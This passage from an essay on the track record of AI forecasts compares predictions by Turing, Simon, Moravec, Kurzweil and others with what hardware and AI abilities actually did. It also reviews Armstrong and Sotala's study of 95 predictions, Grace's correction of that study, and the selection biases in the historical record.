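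In 2008 IEEE Spectrum asked Gordon Moore and other prominent technologists about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will far surpass ours and transform the world. Moore said he didn't expect it to happen, at least for a long time, though he wasn't sure why he felt that way. He noted that evolution gave people more than intellect, including the ability to use their hands, and he didn't see how machines would close the whole gap even if they became intellectually superior. His doubts show that someone can accept Moore's law without accepting every conclusion people draw from it. But they are weak evidence against the hardware argument as applied to language, because he was willing to suppose that machines might surpass people intellectually.

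| Forecast | Hardware | Ability | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: fool 30% of judges by about 2000 | On time, but his estimate was probably far too low | About 25 years late | Mostly right |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion within ten years | No forecast | About 30 years late | Wrong |
| Simon, 1965: any human work by 1985 | No forecast | Still not achieved | Unknown |
| Moravec, 1998: brain-scale home computers before 2030, human-level machines by about 2050 | Speed early, memory far short | Open | Right about training on big computers, wrong about chips |
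| Kurzweil, 1999: everyday speech typing and translating phones by 2009 | On time | Late or wrong | Right that programs would learn from examples |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2002: Turing test by 2029 | Late at the price he gave | Open | Wrong about brain scanning, right about reading |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program could choose the right "pen" | Assumed to be available | Very probably wrong | Right about hand-written knowledge |
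| Dreyfus, 1965: little progress in chess or everyday language | No forecast | Wrong on chess, right for decades on language | Right about the methods of the time |
| Kapor, 2002: no machine passes by 2029 | No forecast | Open | Doubtful that text lacks the knowledge needed |

### Were the early programs short of power?

Moravec blamed the early failures on a lack of computing power, which stayed near 1 MIPS for AI programs from 1960 to 1990. One objection is that this explanation excuses any failure, because a program's defender can always claim that the computer was too slow.

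Moravec's version is better because it can be checked. It implies that fields with faster machines should have progressed during the freeze, and other fields should have progressed faster after 1990.

Some of the evidence fits these predictions. Chess programs ran on the best machines and kept improving. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, longer than most researchers would have waited.

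But chess doesn't fit Moravec's explanation well. Simon's chess forecast failed even though chess programs had the hardware that other programs lacked, so the freeze can't explain that failure. Computing power also wasn't the only thing holding chess back. Stockfish plays at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS. If the slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power also applies to Stockfish, it would still be rated about 2,400 with 1 MIPS, far above the best programs of the early 1970s. Translation doesn't fit well either, because the early projects used some of the largest computers of their day and still disappointed the agencies that funded them.

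By Moravec's own figures, Simon's 1965 forecast would have failed even without the freeze in computing power for AI programs. If that power had kept pace with computers in general, it would have reached about 100,000 MIPS by 1990, only a thousandth of what Moravec thought a human mind needs.

The explanation can't excuse every failure, because Moravec named an amount of computing power that should be enough. Now that home computers have reached it, he can't blame slow hardware for future failures unless he raises the target, as he did when his 1998 estimate for the brain was ten times the one in his 1988 book.

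### A study of 95 predictions

A few famous forecasts may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. At most one of two such experts can be close to right, so expertise is clearly not enough to make a prediction accurate. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

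They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, perhaps because they hope it will save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the claim. Forecasters may still choose dates within their own lifetimes. A 40-year-old who expects AI in twenty years, for example, will probably live to see it, but that prediction doesn't fit the law.

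The study's best-known finding was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. That finding rested on a mistake, which Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The column that was supposed to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data:

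| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, at least in this small sample, with people who had chosen to work on human-level AI expecting it soonest. This may mean that they knew more or that optimists tend to choose such work. We can't tell which from the data, because human-level AI had not yet arrived. The wide spread of dates and the result on the Maes-Garreau law don't depend on the faulty column.

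### How much can we learn from a record like this?

The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample. In an article on the project behind the Kapor bet, Wired observed that people tend to remember only the few that come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has the opposite bias, since its only categories are for forecasts that have failed or are still open.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that short-term forecasts are more likely to end up in the public record. It estimates that the first bias brings the typical forecast forward by less than a few decades and the second by less than a decade. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s supports this. Most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count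 all of them as a single prediction. The field as a whole was probably less overoptimistic than the people whose forecasts were recorded.

Vague wording makes these predictions even harder to score. A machine has passed the Turing test by Turing's standard, but none has passed it by the terms of the Kapor bet. A prediction that machines will match humans "eventually" can never be proved wrong.

The 95 predictions also amount to fewer than 95 independent cases. In an online discussion, *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, someone who had looked through the data said that forecasters rarely cited each other and that many dates seemed to be individual guesses. That reduces the risk of copying, but forecasters who extend the same hardware trend will still tend to make the same mistake. If enough people predict success in about twenty years, decade after decade, some will eventually be right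 by luck. Kurzweil deserves some credit for naming 2029 in 1999 and keeping to it, but if he wins, that will be weak evidence for his method unless brain scanning turns out to have mattered.

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted the speed of cheap hardware better than Kurzweil predicted what people would do with it in 2009, a difference that is hard to explain by selective memory. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation is that people can forecast "grind", the accumulated work of many engineers, much better than they can forecast a new insight. Moore's law is their best example of grind. They point out that anyone who infers a date for AI from it must first show that no new insight is needed, and that forecasters often skip this step. Kurzweil could not have predicted from 1990s hardware trends that researchers would invent the transformer in 2017.
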